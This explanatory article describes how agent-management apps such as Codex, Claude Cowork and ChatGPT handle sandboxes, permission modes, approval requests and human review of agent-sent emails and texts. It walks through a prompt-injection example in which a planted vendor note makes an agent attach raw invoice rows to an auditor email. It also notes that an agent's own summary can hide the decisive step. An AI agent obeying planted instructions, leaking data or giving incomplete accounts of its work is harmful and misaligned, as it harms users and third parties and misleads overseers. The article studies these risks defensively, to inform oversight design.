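# Desktop apps for managing AI agents, and human review of the messages agents draft

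## Where a person can check an agent's work

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps by using tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a web browser or an email account. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) defines a software agent as one that plans and acts on its own toward a user's goal, and excludes tools that only auto-complete code. Agents first became common among programmers, but they now do office work too. In *Agents on the Desktop*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng describes desktop agents that edit local files, read and send messages, and deliver a news summary every morning.

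An agent-management app lets one person start, follow and check the work of several agents. OpenAI's Codex app, for example, runs coding sessions in parallel. Anthropic's Claude app has a feature called Cowork that lets a user describe an outcome, step away and come back to finished work. Some of that work reaches other people under the user's name, so it matters when the user can check it and whether they can still change anything at that point.

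### One task from request to undo

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor "summary totals only". In an agent-management app, this user could approve the plan, approve a single action, edit a draft, inspect the finished work, or undo it afterwards. Few apps offer all five options for every task.

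Before it can begin, the agent needs access to the folder of invoices on the user's computer and to a connector for sending the email. A connector lets an agent read from or act in another service, such as Gmail.

The agent may then draw up a plan: read the invoices, match them against the ledger, write the totals to a file, email the file to the auditor. Coding agents have a plan mode for this. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) explains that the agent first explores the existing code and then proposes which files to change and how, so that the developer can correct a wrong assumption before the agent builds on it. Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, does the same for web tasks. The user can edit the steps directly, and the agent starts work only when the user accepts the plan. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, argue that the early effort is worthwhile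 because a misunderstanding is easier to fix before a run of several hours than after it. In their example, an agent asked to buy a charger for a Surface laptop reasonably plans to search Amazon, but a user who knows that only Microsoft's own site sells the official charger can change that step. Similarly, the user with the invoices might know that one supplier bills under two names and add that to the plan.

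Plan approval varies even within one company's products. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, the older side panel of its browser extension shows a plan with the websites Claude will visit and the buttons "Approve plan" and "Make changes". The newer panel has no such step, and in its manual mode Claude asks for approval of each action. A plan also cannot cover the contents of a document the agent has not opened yet.

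Once the plan is accepted, the agent writes and runs small scripts to match the invoices. It does this in a sandbox, a technically enforced boundary on the files and network an agent can reach. OpenAI explains in *Sandbox* that the Codex agent works without confirmation inside the boundary but must ask the user to go beyond it. OpenAI treats the limits on what the agent can technically do and the rules for when it must ask as separate controls. The sandbox does little to control the email, however, because the message leaves through the connector, using access the user has already granted. Anthropic warns in *Get started with Claude Cowork* that isolation protects the user's computer but does not change what Claude can do through such access.

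Midway through the task, the agent opens a note from a vendor. Someone has planted instructions in it, and the agent follows them, copying the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. This is prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in content an agent reads to divert it from its user's task. The copying appears in the trace, the record of an agent's steps that the app shows to the person checking its work. A user watching the trace could stop the run there. But people hand over a task so they can do something else in the meantime, and watching the trace live takes up much of the time they would have saved.

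The next step, the email, brings an approval request, a pause in which the app shows a proposed action and waits for the person to allow or refuse it. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, the request in ChatGPT is a card that describes the app and the action. Its buttons vary with the account and the action, and can include "Deny", "Allow once" and "Always allow". "Always allow" creates a persistent permission, which lets later actions of the same kind run without an approval request. OpenAI does not offer this button for actions that need additional safety review, which may include sending an email. According to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, each function of a connector in Mistral's product has its own "Always allow" switch, and the company classes functions that send or post data as higher risk.

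Whether the user sees a request also depends on the permission mode, a setting that controls which actions need approval, and from whom or what. Claude Cowork has three modes. If the user has set an email tool to "Needs approval", in Manual mode Claude pauses and asks before sending an email, in Auto mode it sends the email unless an automated check flags it as risky, and in Skip mode it sends the email with no check. For work with real consequences, such as work involving money, important files or "messages sent as you", Anthropic advises users to stay close or consider going back to Manual.

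Even if the request does appear, the user may see a permitted tool, an approved recipient and an unremarkable file name, all accurate, and click "Allow" on a file that contains the wrong rows. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, which a person can recognise only by connecting the proposed action with earlier steps. A local violation is visible in the action itself, as when an agent proposes to send a file to a prohibited recipient. Reading the card carefully would catch a wrong address but not the wrong rows, because the card shows only the file's name.

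Some approval requests let the user do more than approve or reject an action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends adding a Modify button, which opens the action's details for editing. The user might then take the rows out of the attachment. They might also find that the agent has promised to settle every open difference by Friday, which nobody at the company decided. With only Approve and Reject, the user would have to reject the whole message over that promise or let it stand. A stricter arrangement is draft-only access, in which the agent leaves the email in the user's drafts and only the user can send it to the auditor.

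After the run, the user can inspect the result. Magentic-UI lets them review the actions behind an answer or ask the agent follow-up questions. In the invoice task, the reconciliation file is still on the user's computer, where a mistake has not yet hurt anyone, but the email has already arrived. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) argues that a checkpoint after a message is delivered records consent too late. It also warns that the system that acted may be the one that writes the explanation, and that a concise summary can hide the step that decided the outcome. For example, the agent here could truthfully report that it had sent report.csv to the auditor.

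The remaining option is to undo what the agent did. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were: a full record of the earlier state must exist, the person must already have the authority to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. If the agent has overwritten part of the user's private ledger, a saved copy can make it possible to meet all three, though restoring the whole file may erase whatever a colleague has added since. The email no longer meets the third condition once it reaches the auditor.

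Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes on this basis and suggest a rule for each. The examples below apply their classes to the invoice task.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Reading an invoice | Act without asking |
| Restorable | Putting back a saved state, with no outsider having seen the change | Editing a private spreadsheet after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
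| Compensable | A further step at a known, limited cost | Adding a supplier record that the user can later close | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Changing who can open the invoice folder | Ask each time |
| Irreversible | No recovery possible | Emailing the auditor | Never act alone |

The last rule still allows an email that the user has explicitly approved. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) puts email in that row, but *Revisable by Design* (2026) pairs a sent email with a follow-up correction, much as it pairs a booked ticket with a cancellation fee. Whether email belongs there probably depends on the mistake. Sending the right total repairs most of the damage from a wrong one, but a correction doesn't help if the email disclosed the raw rows and the auditor has already read them.

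### Why a message differs from a code change

Claude Cowork runs on the same architecture as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the checking habits people bring to these apps often come from programming too. Code is unusually easy to review. A change can sit on a separate branch, a parallel line of versions, while the main version stays as it was. OpenAI's Codex app can also keep an agent's changes in a worktree, a second working copy of the project. The developer opens a diff, a view of which lines changed, attaches comments to individual lines, and keeps or reverts the changes. OpenAI says these comments are often the fastest way to guide the agent to a fix.

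Tests add a check that needs nobody's attention. Passing them doesn't guarantee that the code is correct, though Dhanorkar and colleagues describe developers who treat it as a guarantee. Still, tests catch some errors that a tired reader would miss. Carelessness early on does less harm when there are all these later chances to catch mistakes. Felder and colleagues interviewed some developers who had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the code or expected to inspect it afterwards.

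Approving an email on the assumption that it can be undone later is a mistake. A message takes effect when somebody reads it, and deleting the stored copy doesn't make the reader forget it. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a rollback can restore a code repository, while a sent message remains public.

A message is also sent in the user's name, so the auditor will take the email as the user's own word and may hold the company to it. The auditor cannot see the trace and may not know that an agent wrote the email. Shi and DiFranzo point out that an operator can have a complete technical record of an action even though the person it affected was not notified and has no way to get it corrected.

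An email can have every figure correct and still strike the auditor as evasive, go to a colleague who should not see it, or commit the company to a date. Software can check an address against a list of permitted ones, but it can't tell whether this auditor should hear about a disputed invoice today. That depends on a relationship that the user knows and the agent mostly does not.

Released code can also do permanent harm. It can delete customer records or expose a password, and reverting the code doesn't restore the records or make the password secret again. Messages are easier to review in one respect, because most are short and a user needs no technical training to read them. A draft email is about as harmless as an unmerged branch, but the danger is how quickly it can be sent. Programmers have built several stages between writing code and releasing it, whereas an agent with a connector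 and a persistent permission can write an email and send it immediately.

### How much to check, and what to hand over

Anyone who designs a desktop app for managing AI agents has to decide how much time and attention one person should have to spend checking agents (the oversight burden) and which actions an agent may take without a person's approval (the automation scope).

Reducing the number of approval requests makes each one harder to judge. If the agent had to ask before opening the folder, running each script and writing each file, the invoice task might produce a dozen requests. Six agents working at that rate would produce 72, and attention declines as requests add up, an effect known as approval fatigue. Widening the automation scope removes most of these requests, but each one that remains then follows a longer run of steps that nobody watched, so the person has more to check.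 The request to send report.csv was hard to assess because the agent had done so much beforehand without asking.

A wider scope reduces the burden on people less than the number of requests suggests. Shi and DiFranzo argue that verification moves elsewhere when step-by-step supervision recedes. People still have to decide beforehand what the agent may touch, and to validate the result and repair any damage afterwards. Mozannar and colleagues, who say they aim to keep the burden of human involvement minimal, see people's ability to oversee and manage agents as the main limit on running many at once.

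One way to ease the conflict is to focus review where it matters most. Shi and DiFranzo would place checkpoints before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, at moments of high uncertainty, and where an action affects people other than the user. By that standard, the agent can read and sort invoices without asking but must stop before it emails the auditor. It did stop there in the invoice task, but the user still approved the wrong file because the request showed the file name and recipient without the source of the contents.

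## Supervising several coding agents in the Codex desktop app

OpenAI released the Codex app for macOS on 2 February 2026 (TestingCatalog, *OpenAI launches Codex app for Mac to manage coding agents*, 2026). OpenAI's launch statement (2026) called it "a command center for agents". Agents could by then work on their own for hours or days, and OpenAI argued that directing and supervising them had become the hard part, and that code editors and terminals were not built for this. To show how much an agent could do, the company had Codex build a racing game from one detailed prompt, followed only by generic reminders to keep improving it. The agent used more than 7 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) and tested the game by playing it.

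A Windows version followed in March and a Linux preview on 11 August, according to *Codex CLI Desktop Integration Patterns* (Vaughan, 2026). By July, more than 5 million people were using Codex every week, over a million of them for work other than software.

That month OpenAI also merged the app into ChatGPT. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) confirms that, from 9 July, updating the Codex app turned it into a new ChatGPT desktop app with Chat for conversation, Work for documents and tasks across connected services, and Codex for software. According to OpenAI's *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app*, Codex remains a separate view that the user opens from a menu at the top left, and it has its own history. Someone with agents running in both Work and Codex therefore has to check two places. The previous ChatGPT app continues as ChatGPT Classic.

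Some early users found the new layout confusing. *ChatGPT Work and ChatGPT Classic* (Tsai, 2026) collects reactions from the first days. In one, Federico Viticci calls the difference between ordinary chats, Work with its connectors, and Codex with its local files "the new UX hell for these companies".

### Threads and worktrees

In the Codex view, each project holds threads and usually represents one folder of code. A thread is a single session with an agent, made up of the user's prompts, the model's replies and tool calls. Several threads can run at once. While a thread runs, a task sidebar can show the agent's plan, sources, the files it has produced and a summary. Since July, users have been able to ask about their agents aloud and coordinate several in one conversation, according to *ChatGPT Business catatan rilis*, the Indonesian edition of OpenAI's release notes.

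When starting a thread, the user chooses where it runs. A Local thread works directly in the user's project folder. A Cloud thread runs on OpenAI's machines, from a copy of the code that the user has put on GitHub. A Worktree thread runs on the user's computer but in a separate copy of the project, and is meant for several agents working side by side.

Worktrees are a feature of Git, the program most developers use to record a project's history as a series of saved states, called commits. Each worktree has its own copy of the project's files, but all of them share one history. If two agents edited the same folder, one could overwrite a line the other had just written, and either one's changes might have caused a failing test. In separate worktrees, each agent's tests run with only that agent's changes.

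Git allows a branch to be open in only one worktree at a time. OpenAI's *Worktrees* explains that a branch is a single pointer to the latest commit, and two worktrees moving it at once could lose work. Codex avoids the problem by starting each worktree from a commit without opening a branch. A developer who likes the result can create a branch in the worktree and finish the job there, or use Handoff, which OpenAI defines as moving a thread and its work between Local and Worktree. Handoff is useful when the developer can run only one copy of the program they are building, and so has to test the change in their usual folder. The app deletes old worktrees to save disk space, but first saves a snapshot that the developer can restore.

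Separate copies postpone some conflicts but don't prevent them. If two agents rewrite the same function differently, neither will notice, and the developer has to reconcile the versions later. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* still advises against letting two threads modify the same files. The sandbox, not the worktree, is the security boundary that limits what an agent can reach.

### What an agent may do without asking

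In a folder under version control, the agent runs by default in a sandbox that lets it write in the workspace, which is the project folder plus temporary directories such as /tmp. The agent must ask before going beyond the sandbox's limits. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes these settings in detail.

| Action | Default |
|---|---|
| Read or edit files in the workspace | No request |
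| Run routine local commands there, such as tests | No request |
| Search the web | No request, but results come from an index that OpenAI maintains |
| Write to the folders .git, .codex or .agents | Read-only in the sandbox, even inside the workspace |
| Edit files outside the workspace | Approval request |
| Run a command that needs the network | Approval request |
| Call a connector function whose label declares side effects | Codex can raise an approval request |
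| Call a connector function whose label declares it destructive | Approval request every time |

The .git folder holds the project's history, and .codex can hold settings for the agent. Both are read-only, so an agent working inside the sandbox cannot erase the record of earlier versions or loosen its own rules. In a worktree, .git is a small file pointing to the folder that holds the shared history, and that folder is also read-only.

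For a folder without version control, Codex recommends starting in read-only mode, in which it asks before editing a file or running a command. That makes sense because such a folder may have no earlier version to restore.

The defaults restrict writing more tightly than reading. Editing a file outside the workspace triggers a request, but OpenAI does not list reading one among the triggers. OpenAI explains that a user can keep an agent away from a file of passwords by making that file unreadable in a separate permission profile. With the network off, a command cannot send what it has read to an outside server. Much of the protection for private files comes from this restriction, and a user who turns the network on for convenience loses it.

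The rules for connectors are weaker than the rules for files. The operating system enforces the file boundary, but for connectors Codex relies on how the connector's maker labeled each function. If the maker forgets to label a function as posting to a public channel, the default rule does not apply to it.

When a request appears, the user can approve the action once or for the rest of the session, and OpenAI recommends the narrower choice when in doubt. Developers can also write rules that always allow, always forbid or always ask about commands beginning with certain words. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its page on permissions, lists three permission modes for the app: "Ask for approval", which is the recommended starting point; Auto-review, which sends requests to an automated reviewer; and "Full access", which removes both the sandbox and the approval requests. The last two appear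 in the menu only after the user turns them on in the settings.

### Reviewing the changes

The agent can edit freely in the workspace, so the developer does most of the checking afterward. The app's review pane shows the edits as a diff. By default, the diff covers all uncommitted changes, but the developer can narrow it to the agent's most recent turn or widen it to the whole branch.

The developer can then stage the changes they want to keep, which marks them for inclusion in the next commit, and revert the rest. They can stage or revert the entire diff, one file, or one hunk, Git's name for a continuous block of changed lines. If an agent fixes a bug correctly but needlessly rewrites a neighbouring function, the developer can keep the fix and revert the rewrite without involving the agent again. For anything more complicated, they can comment on specific lines and then send a message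 telling the agent to address the comments. Since July they can also edit the code directly in the diff.

According to OpenAI's *Review*, the pane shows every uncommitted change in the repository, including the developer's own. In a Local thread, "Revert all" could therefore discard the developer's edits along with the agent's. A worktree reduces this risk, unless the developer carried uncommitted edits into it at the start.

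The /review command runs a code review and places its comments in the same pane, next to the relevant lines. OpenAI's manual also recommends asking the agent to write tests, run them and look for regressions before a person accepts any changes. These checks catch obvious faults before a person reads the code, but if the agent misunderstood the request, its tests may contain the same misunderstanding.

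### Scheduled tasks, notifications and phones

Codex can run scheduled tasks, called automations. OpenAI uses them for jobs such as sorting new bug reports each day and summarising failed tests. An automation can start a new thread each time or continue an existing one. It can run in its own worktree if the project uses Git, but without Git it runs directly in the project folder.

The May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Automations* describes an inbox called Triage that collects runs with findings for the user. The app archives runs with nothing to report. OpenAI now directs users to a Scheduled tab, where they can review every run.

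An automation runs with approval requests turned off unless an organisation's administrator forbids that setting, and an action that would have needed approval fails. This prevents an agent from waiting all night for an answer or going beyond its limits while nobody is watching, but the agent may finish with part of its task undone. By contrast, OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* warns that an event-triggered task in ChatGPT, such as one that responds to each new message in a Slack channel, may pause when an action requires approval.

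For ordinary threads, the app sends a notification when an agent finishes or needs approval, but by default only while the app is in the background. A developer reading one thread's diff therefore isn't notified when another thread needs approval, unless they change the setting.

Since May, users have also been able to answer agents from a phone. OpenAI argues in *Work with Codex from anywhere* (2026) that a quick check-in can keep a thread moving and prevent rework. Users can see diffs, test results, terminal output and screenshots on the phone, and send approvals and new instructions. The files and commands stay on the computer, which has to be awake and online (OpenAI, *Remote connections*). A phone is adequate for reading a single command, but the app also lets people review changes across dozens of files on one, which is much harder.

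### Three agents during one meeting

Suppose a developer maintains an online shop. At ten o'clock they start one agent to fix a bug that charges some customers twice for delivery, and another to replace an outdated payment library. A scheduled agent starts at the same time to look for mistakes in yesterday's commits. Each agent has its own worktree and uses the default permissions. The developer then leaves for an hour-long meeting.

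The first agent reads the checkout code, changes two files and runs the tests. It does all of this inside the workspace, so it never asks for permission. It finishes at 10:20, and the developer's computer shows a notification. If the developer has connected a phone, the notification can appear there too. The diff remains available for review even if the developer ignores the notification.

At 10:05, the second agent has to download the new library, which needs network access, so it stops and asks for approval. This is the only event of the morning that holds up work until the developer responds. On the phone, the developer sees an install command and approves it once. The approval carries some risk because package installers often run code that comes with the package, and this one will run with access the sandbox had denied. The developer should at least check that the package name is the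 one they expected. Without a phone, this agent would have sat idle for 55 minutes while the other two carried on.

The scheduled agent tries to download the logs of a failed overnight test. This also requires network access, but the command fails and no approval request appears. The agent continues with the files it has, then finds and reports a suspicious change to the discount rules. If it had found nothing in the code, it might not have reported anything, and the app would have archived the run as though there were no problem. The developer can guard against this by telling the agent in the task's instructions to report failed downloads.

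At eleven the developer returns to a short diff for the delivery bug, a long one for the payment library and one finding in the inbox. Answering one request in an hour was light work, but most of the oversight burden is the reading they now have to do. The delivery fix may take five minutes to read, while the library change might touch forty files that handle customers' money. The app lets agents work in parallel, but the developer still reads their diffs one at a time, and a fourth or fifth agent would have added another.

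### How Antigravity and the Claude app compare

Google launched Antigravity, its own development environment for agents, in November 2025, with one view for editing code and another for managing several agents at once. Codex centres review on the diff, whereas Antigravity gave more weight to artifacts, Google's term for task lists, plans, screenshots and recordings of the agent using a browser. Users could comment on these while the agent kept working. A recording of a successful checkout is quicker to judge than the code behind it, and people who can't program can judge it too. But it shows only the path the agent recorded, so it can't replace the diff when reviewing a change to payment code.

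Anthropic combined its agents in one app before OpenAI did. In April 2026, heise online's *OpenAI counters Anthropic with major Codex update* noted that the Claude app already bundled Cowork with Claude Code. It described OpenAI as catching up in several areas while putting more emphasis on parallel background work. Claude Code can also give each session its own worktree.

Codex's default permissions depend mainly on where an action takes effect, while Claude Code's permission modes depend more on the type of action. The blog BitsMinds lists five modes in the desktop app. "Ask permissions" prompts before edits and commands, "Accept edits" lets file edits through, "Plan" allows no edits, "Auto" adds a background safety check, and "Bypass permissions" skips every prompt. For the delivery bug, "Ask permissions" could have interrupted the developer at each edit and test run, while the Codex default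 interrupted them at none. The stricter mode gives a person more chances to stop a mistake early, but it can also fill a meeting with notifications. The Manual mode of Anthropic's browser extension has the same tradeoff.

### Work without a diff or tests

Much of this arrangement suits office work equally well. An agent that prepares a budget can run in its own thread, follow a schedule, notify its user and stop for approval. The Codex sidebar can preview documents, spreadsheets, presentations and PDF files, so the user can inspect a result without searching for the file on disk.

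Most of the features that make code easy to check are unavailable in an ordinary folder, because the review pane and worktrees work only in a Git repository. If two agents revise the same budget in an ordinary folder, they work on the same file instead of separate copies, and there is no button to revert one paragraph. Putting the folder under Git is of limited help for Word and Excel files, because Git compares lines of text and these files are stored in a compressed format that it cannot display that way.

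Spreadsheets and presentations usually have no test suite. OpenAI's *Codex app features* suggests telling the agent which checks matter, then asking it how it checked the result. This is sensible, but the answer is the agent's own account of its work. OpenAI says its finance team uses ChatGPT Work to find source data, reconcile it, make slides and verify the results, so the same agent produces the figures and checks them.

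To check figures, a user can keep a copy of the original file and require the new totals to match a ledger that the agent cannot edit, which works much like a test. For a contract, Word's comparison feature can show which sentences have changed. Neither method helps much with a newly written report, which has no earlier version or total to compare against. The user has to read it and know the subject well enough to notice what is missing.

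## Sending texts and emails from ChatGPT and Claude

In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both made it easier for their agents to send messages themselves. OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT send texts through Apple's Messages app. Anthropic added sending, replying and forwarding to its Gmail connector, which had only been able to read mail and prepare drafts. Both companies started with the rule that a person approves each message, but both also offer settings that let an agent send a message before the user has read it.

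### The Apple Messages plugin

OpenAI announced a text-messaging plugin on 20 August in its *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026). On Macs with Apple's own processors, it lets ChatGPT read and search the user's conversations, draft replies and send them. The plugin handles iMessage, SMS and RCS, the standard that is replacing SMS. By default, ChatGPT asks the user to approve both the message and its recipients before sending.

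iPhone in Canada's *OpenAI ChatGPT Adds Apple Messages Plugin for Mac Users* (2026) shows one of these requests. It asks "Send this to 'Book Club'?" above a drafted text about 13 September at 6pm, with a Continue button. To write such a text, an agent might search the group's conversation for the dates people suggested and compare them with the user's calendar.

The request shows the whole message, so the user can read it in a few seconds and notice an odd tone or a mistyped hour. In the invoice task, the request showed only a file name. However, the user still can't see why the agent chose 13 September. If a member wrote last week that she would be away that day, the user has to remember it or reopen the conversation. They also have to remember who belongs to the book club, since the request shows the group's name but not its members.

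OpenAI's guide to the plugin describes two ways to approve sending, according to iClarified's *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin* (2026). "Allow once" covers a single message, while "Always allow sending to this chat" gives lasting permission for that one conversation. OpenAI warns that the second option removes the final review before a message is sent, and that people should enable it only if they find the risk acceptable.

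The persistent permission limits where texts can go, but the agent can still draw on other conversations when it writes them. Suppose the user has let the agent text their book club, and a member asks for the address of the next meeting. The agent finds the address in the user's private conversation with the host and copies it along with the next line, which contains the front door code. It sends both to the whole group before the user knows that anyone asked. If the user had to approve each message, they could have deleted the code first.

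Prompt injection is another danger, because anyone with the user's phone number can send text that the agent may read. If the agent's permission covers only the book club, a stranger who hides instructions in an SMS gains little, since they can't see what the agent sends to the group. A member of the group could gain more by hiding instructions in the group chat and reading the agent's reply there.

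To bring the requests back, the user opens Settings, goes to "Computer use", selects "Manage" next to Messages and removes the chat from the always-allowed list. If they forget, a permission they granted while planning a party will still apply when the group starts discussing something more private.

OpenAI also acknowledges that the Messages plugin can conflict with other permission settings. If a task has "Full access", or runs with approval requests turned off in some other way, the plugin may be unable to display the confirmation it needs before sending. A developer who gives a coding task full access and then asks the same agent to text a colleague may find that the text never goes out. OpenAI suggests switching the task to "Ask for approval" or "Approve for me". The fault is a nuisance, but leaving a message unsent is safer than sending it without confirmation.

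Some accounts of the plugin omit that ChatGPT, by default, asks before sending a message. OECD's *ChatGPT Integration on Mac Sends iMessages Without User Consent* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's public monitor of AI incidents, leaves this out and describes "a security flaw" that lets ChatGPT send messages without approval. The entry identifies no message that ChatGPT sent without permission. The flaw it describes appears to be the persistent permission. That option deserves criticism, but users have to select it separately for each chat.

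The request to approve a text comes from ChatGPT, while macOS controls what the app can access. During setup, the user gives the app three macOS permissions. AppleScript lets it send commands to other programs, Accessibility lets it operate their windows and buttons, and Full Disk Access lets it read files that macOS normally protects. According to MacRumors (2026), the plugin also needs access to contact names. After the user grants these permissions, macOS doesn't check individual messages, so the user relies on OpenAI's software to prompt for approval each time.

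A company can take the decision away from its staff by having administrators disable the plugin through the existing Computer Use control, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026), the release notes for company accounts. Disabling the plugin is more restrictive than necessary for a firm that would accept texts with approval for each one and wants to rule out only the persistent permission.

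### Contacts who never opted in

The approval request protects against sending an unwanted message, but it doesn't protect the people whose messages the agent reads. According to OpenAI, as reported in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026), installing the plugin doesn't start a search or build an index, and ChatGPT opens a conversation only when the user asks for something that requires it. The user decides all of this, and the other people in the conversation are not notified.

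Paul Walsh, a security and privacy expert whom Sataua interviewed, compared the plugin to spyware. He was concerned that his contacts "will never know that I have a third party inside that application". Dave Richardson, chief technology officer of the mobile security company Lookout, found the comparison too strong, because spyware takes information without the device owner's permission and this feature is off until the owner turns it on. But he also saw significant risk. End-to-end encryption makes a message readable only on the devices that send and receive it, and Richardson said people lose many of its benefits when they let another company's software read the messages on one of those devices.

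The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which advises journalists on digital security, calls this a problem of human trust more than of technology. A contact could always take a screenshot of a private message and store it with any cloud provider. Walsh thinks a screenshot is different, since it betrays a confidence once and doesn't bring a third party into the conversation. The plugin also makes disclosure much easier. Someone has to remember an old message and look for it before taking a screenshot, whereas an agent can search years of conversations to answer one question.

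Accounts differ on how much of this stays on the Mac. OpenAI told Sataua that the desktop app stores its conversations locally by default. If the user chooses cloud storage, any message text in a conversation is subject to the cloud's retention rules and may be used in ChatGPT's stored memories of the user. Thurrott, a technology news site, reports OpenAI's assurance that the plugin runs locally and that ChatGPT isn't sending private messages to OpenAI's servers. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which corrected its first description of the processing, says that OpenAI processes a user's conversation whenever they use ChatGPT. Local storage is therefore better established than local processing, and doesn't prove it.

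The question matters most to people with a professional duty of confidentiality. Holland & Hart's *Is AI Reading Your Attorney-Client Text Message?* urges lawyers to consider what the plugin means for confidentiality. Even a lawyer who declines to install it can't tell whether a client has installed it.

Claude could send texts earlier than ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Read and Send iMessages* (2026) describes a connector for Apple's Messages app that was added to Claude's directory in March. The connector has separate functions for searching contacts, reading messages, finding unread ones and sending. It can't leave a draft in Messages, so the user has to check the text in Claude before it is sent. Anthropic advises people to use connectors only from developers they trust, because it doesn't control which functions those developers provide.

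### Claude's Gmail connector

Claude's connector can save drafts in Gmail. It can also search the mailbox, open attachments, apply labels, and send, reply to and forward emails. Outside Auto mode, Claude asks for approval by default before sending, replying to or forwarding an email, according to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*. In Auto mode, Claude can do so without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic says the check can miss risky actions.

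So in Auto mode, Claude can send an email without the user seeing its text or recipients. In the invoice task, the auditor might write back to ask for last year's total, and Claude might reply with the figure for the wrong year. Outside Auto mode, the user would see the reply before it was sent and could notice the mistake. In Auto mode, the automated check might find nothing risky in a short reply to a known correspondent, and it would need information from the company's accounts to detect the error.

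In late October 2026, Anthropic began rolling out Auto mode as the default in most Claude apps. Previously, someone had to choose Auto mode before Claude could send email on these terms. Now a user who has never opened the settings may already be in Auto mode. It is still true that Claude asks by default "outside Auto mode", as Anthropic specifies, but the claim is misleading without that condition.

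Users who want to approve every email can switch to Manual mode, or stay in Auto mode and set the sending function's permission to "Always ask", where that option is available. The "Needs approval" setting in Claude Cowork, however, doesn't override Auto mode, so anyone who chose it to read each message before it's sent should also check the permission mode.

On Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, owners of the organisation's account decide whether members can connect Gmail and whether they may let Claude send email without asking each time. If the organisation requires approval, that requirement applies in Auto mode too. For a company worried about hurried staff, requiring approval is more dependable than reminding them to use Manual mode, because it doesn't rely on each employee finding the right setting.

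When a user connects Gmail, Google's authorisation screen lists permission to send email, even if the user wants Claude only for searching. After that, Anthropic's settings determine whether Claude asks before using that permission. In organisations that use Google Workspace, Google's business version of Gmail, Calendar and Drive, an administrator may have to mark Claude as a trusted application before anyone can connect it. This step controls access but doesn't require a person to review each message.

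The three sending actions carry different risks, although Anthropic's default treats them alike. A reply usually goes to someone already in the exchange. Forwarding shows other people's words to a new reader, who may also receive the earlier messages quoted below. If instructions planted in one email tell Claude to send another email to an outside address, forwarding is the obvious way to do it. Users therefore have more reason to keep approval for forwarding than for replying.

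Claude can also reach people without sending an ordinary email. It can create events, manage attendees and accept or decline invitations through the Google Calendar connector, and share files through Google Drive. These actions can inform colleagues or commit the user to something. By default, they need approval outside Auto mode, as email does. If a user restricts only the email functions, Claude could still accept a meeting for them.

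### Email from ChatGPT, and agents that write first

ChatGPT's permissions work differently for email than for texts. For connected apps such as Gmail, OpenAI describes four levels, which vary by account and app. "Always ask" requires approval even for reading. "Allow read actions" lets ChatGPT read freely, but it must ask before changing anything. "Allow low-risk actions" approves low-risk actions automatically, while riskier ones may need confirmation or be refused. "Allow all actions" removes further approval requests.

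OpenAI lists sending an email among the actions that may need additional review, so a user who chooses "Allow low-risk actions" can expect an approval request for most emails, though OpenAI doesn't guarantee one every time. The standard options for a whole account or workspace don't include "Allow all actions", but OpenAI may offer it for a single app or connected account.

OpenAI doesn't offer members of a managed workspace a persistent "Always allow" for actions in connected apps. Administrators can choose an approval level for the whole workspace, but OpenAI says these levels don't override the organisation's other restrictions or OpenAI's safety protections. An employee using ChatGPT at work may therefore still be asked to approve a routine email that they could send from a personal account without approval.

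Since 28 August, people have been able to connect several Gmail accounts to ChatGPT and use them in one conversation. This helps with finding a free evening across work and home calendars, but it also means checking which account an email will come from before approving it. A complaint to a landlord reads differently coming from the user's work address. OpenAI advises people to review the account along with the app and the proposed action.

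Since 25 August, a new Gmail message can also start a scheduled task. The pause for approval is especially important for these tasks, because the sender chooses when the agent starts and part of what it reads. In its guidance on the ChatGPT agent, OpenAI advises against open-ended instructions such as "Check my email and handle everything". An instruction to summarise messages from one client gives a stranger's email much less chance to redirect the agent.

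OpenAI's Dots, personal agents launched in September 2026, act even more independently. OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Fortune, 2026) reports that a dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases on its own initiative, through the accounts the user has connected.

Messages are harder to review when an agent drafts them on its own initiative. A user who asked for a text to the book club knows why a request has appeared. If a dot requests permission to send an email the user never thought of, the user has to work out the reason for writing to this person before judging the wording. Many people will be tempted to judge only the wording, since that is what they have in front of them.

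OpenAI's *Note de lansare* (2026), the Romanian edition of its release notes, introduces a wallet from which a dot can pay with a saved card. Before each payment, the user reviews the merchant, the items, the total and the card, then authorises the purchase with Face ID, Touch ID or a similar check. An agent may be able to click "Continue", but it can't supply a fingerprint, so this check is stronger evidence of the user's consent than a click. But it covers only payments made through the wallet. It doesn't cover an email accepting a builder's quote, which can cost the user far more than a purchase such as a sweater.

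### Five arrangements for sending

Besides its "Always allow" switches, Mistral offers a permission that lasts for one session. This suits a batch of similar messages, such as thirty invitations to the same event. It expires without the user having to remember to revoke it, unlike ChatGPT's permission for a chat. Mistakes can still happen during a long session, especially if the user moves on from the invitations to more sensitive messages.

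These products combine five basic arrangements. They differ mainly in when the person sees a message and in which later messages one decision covers.

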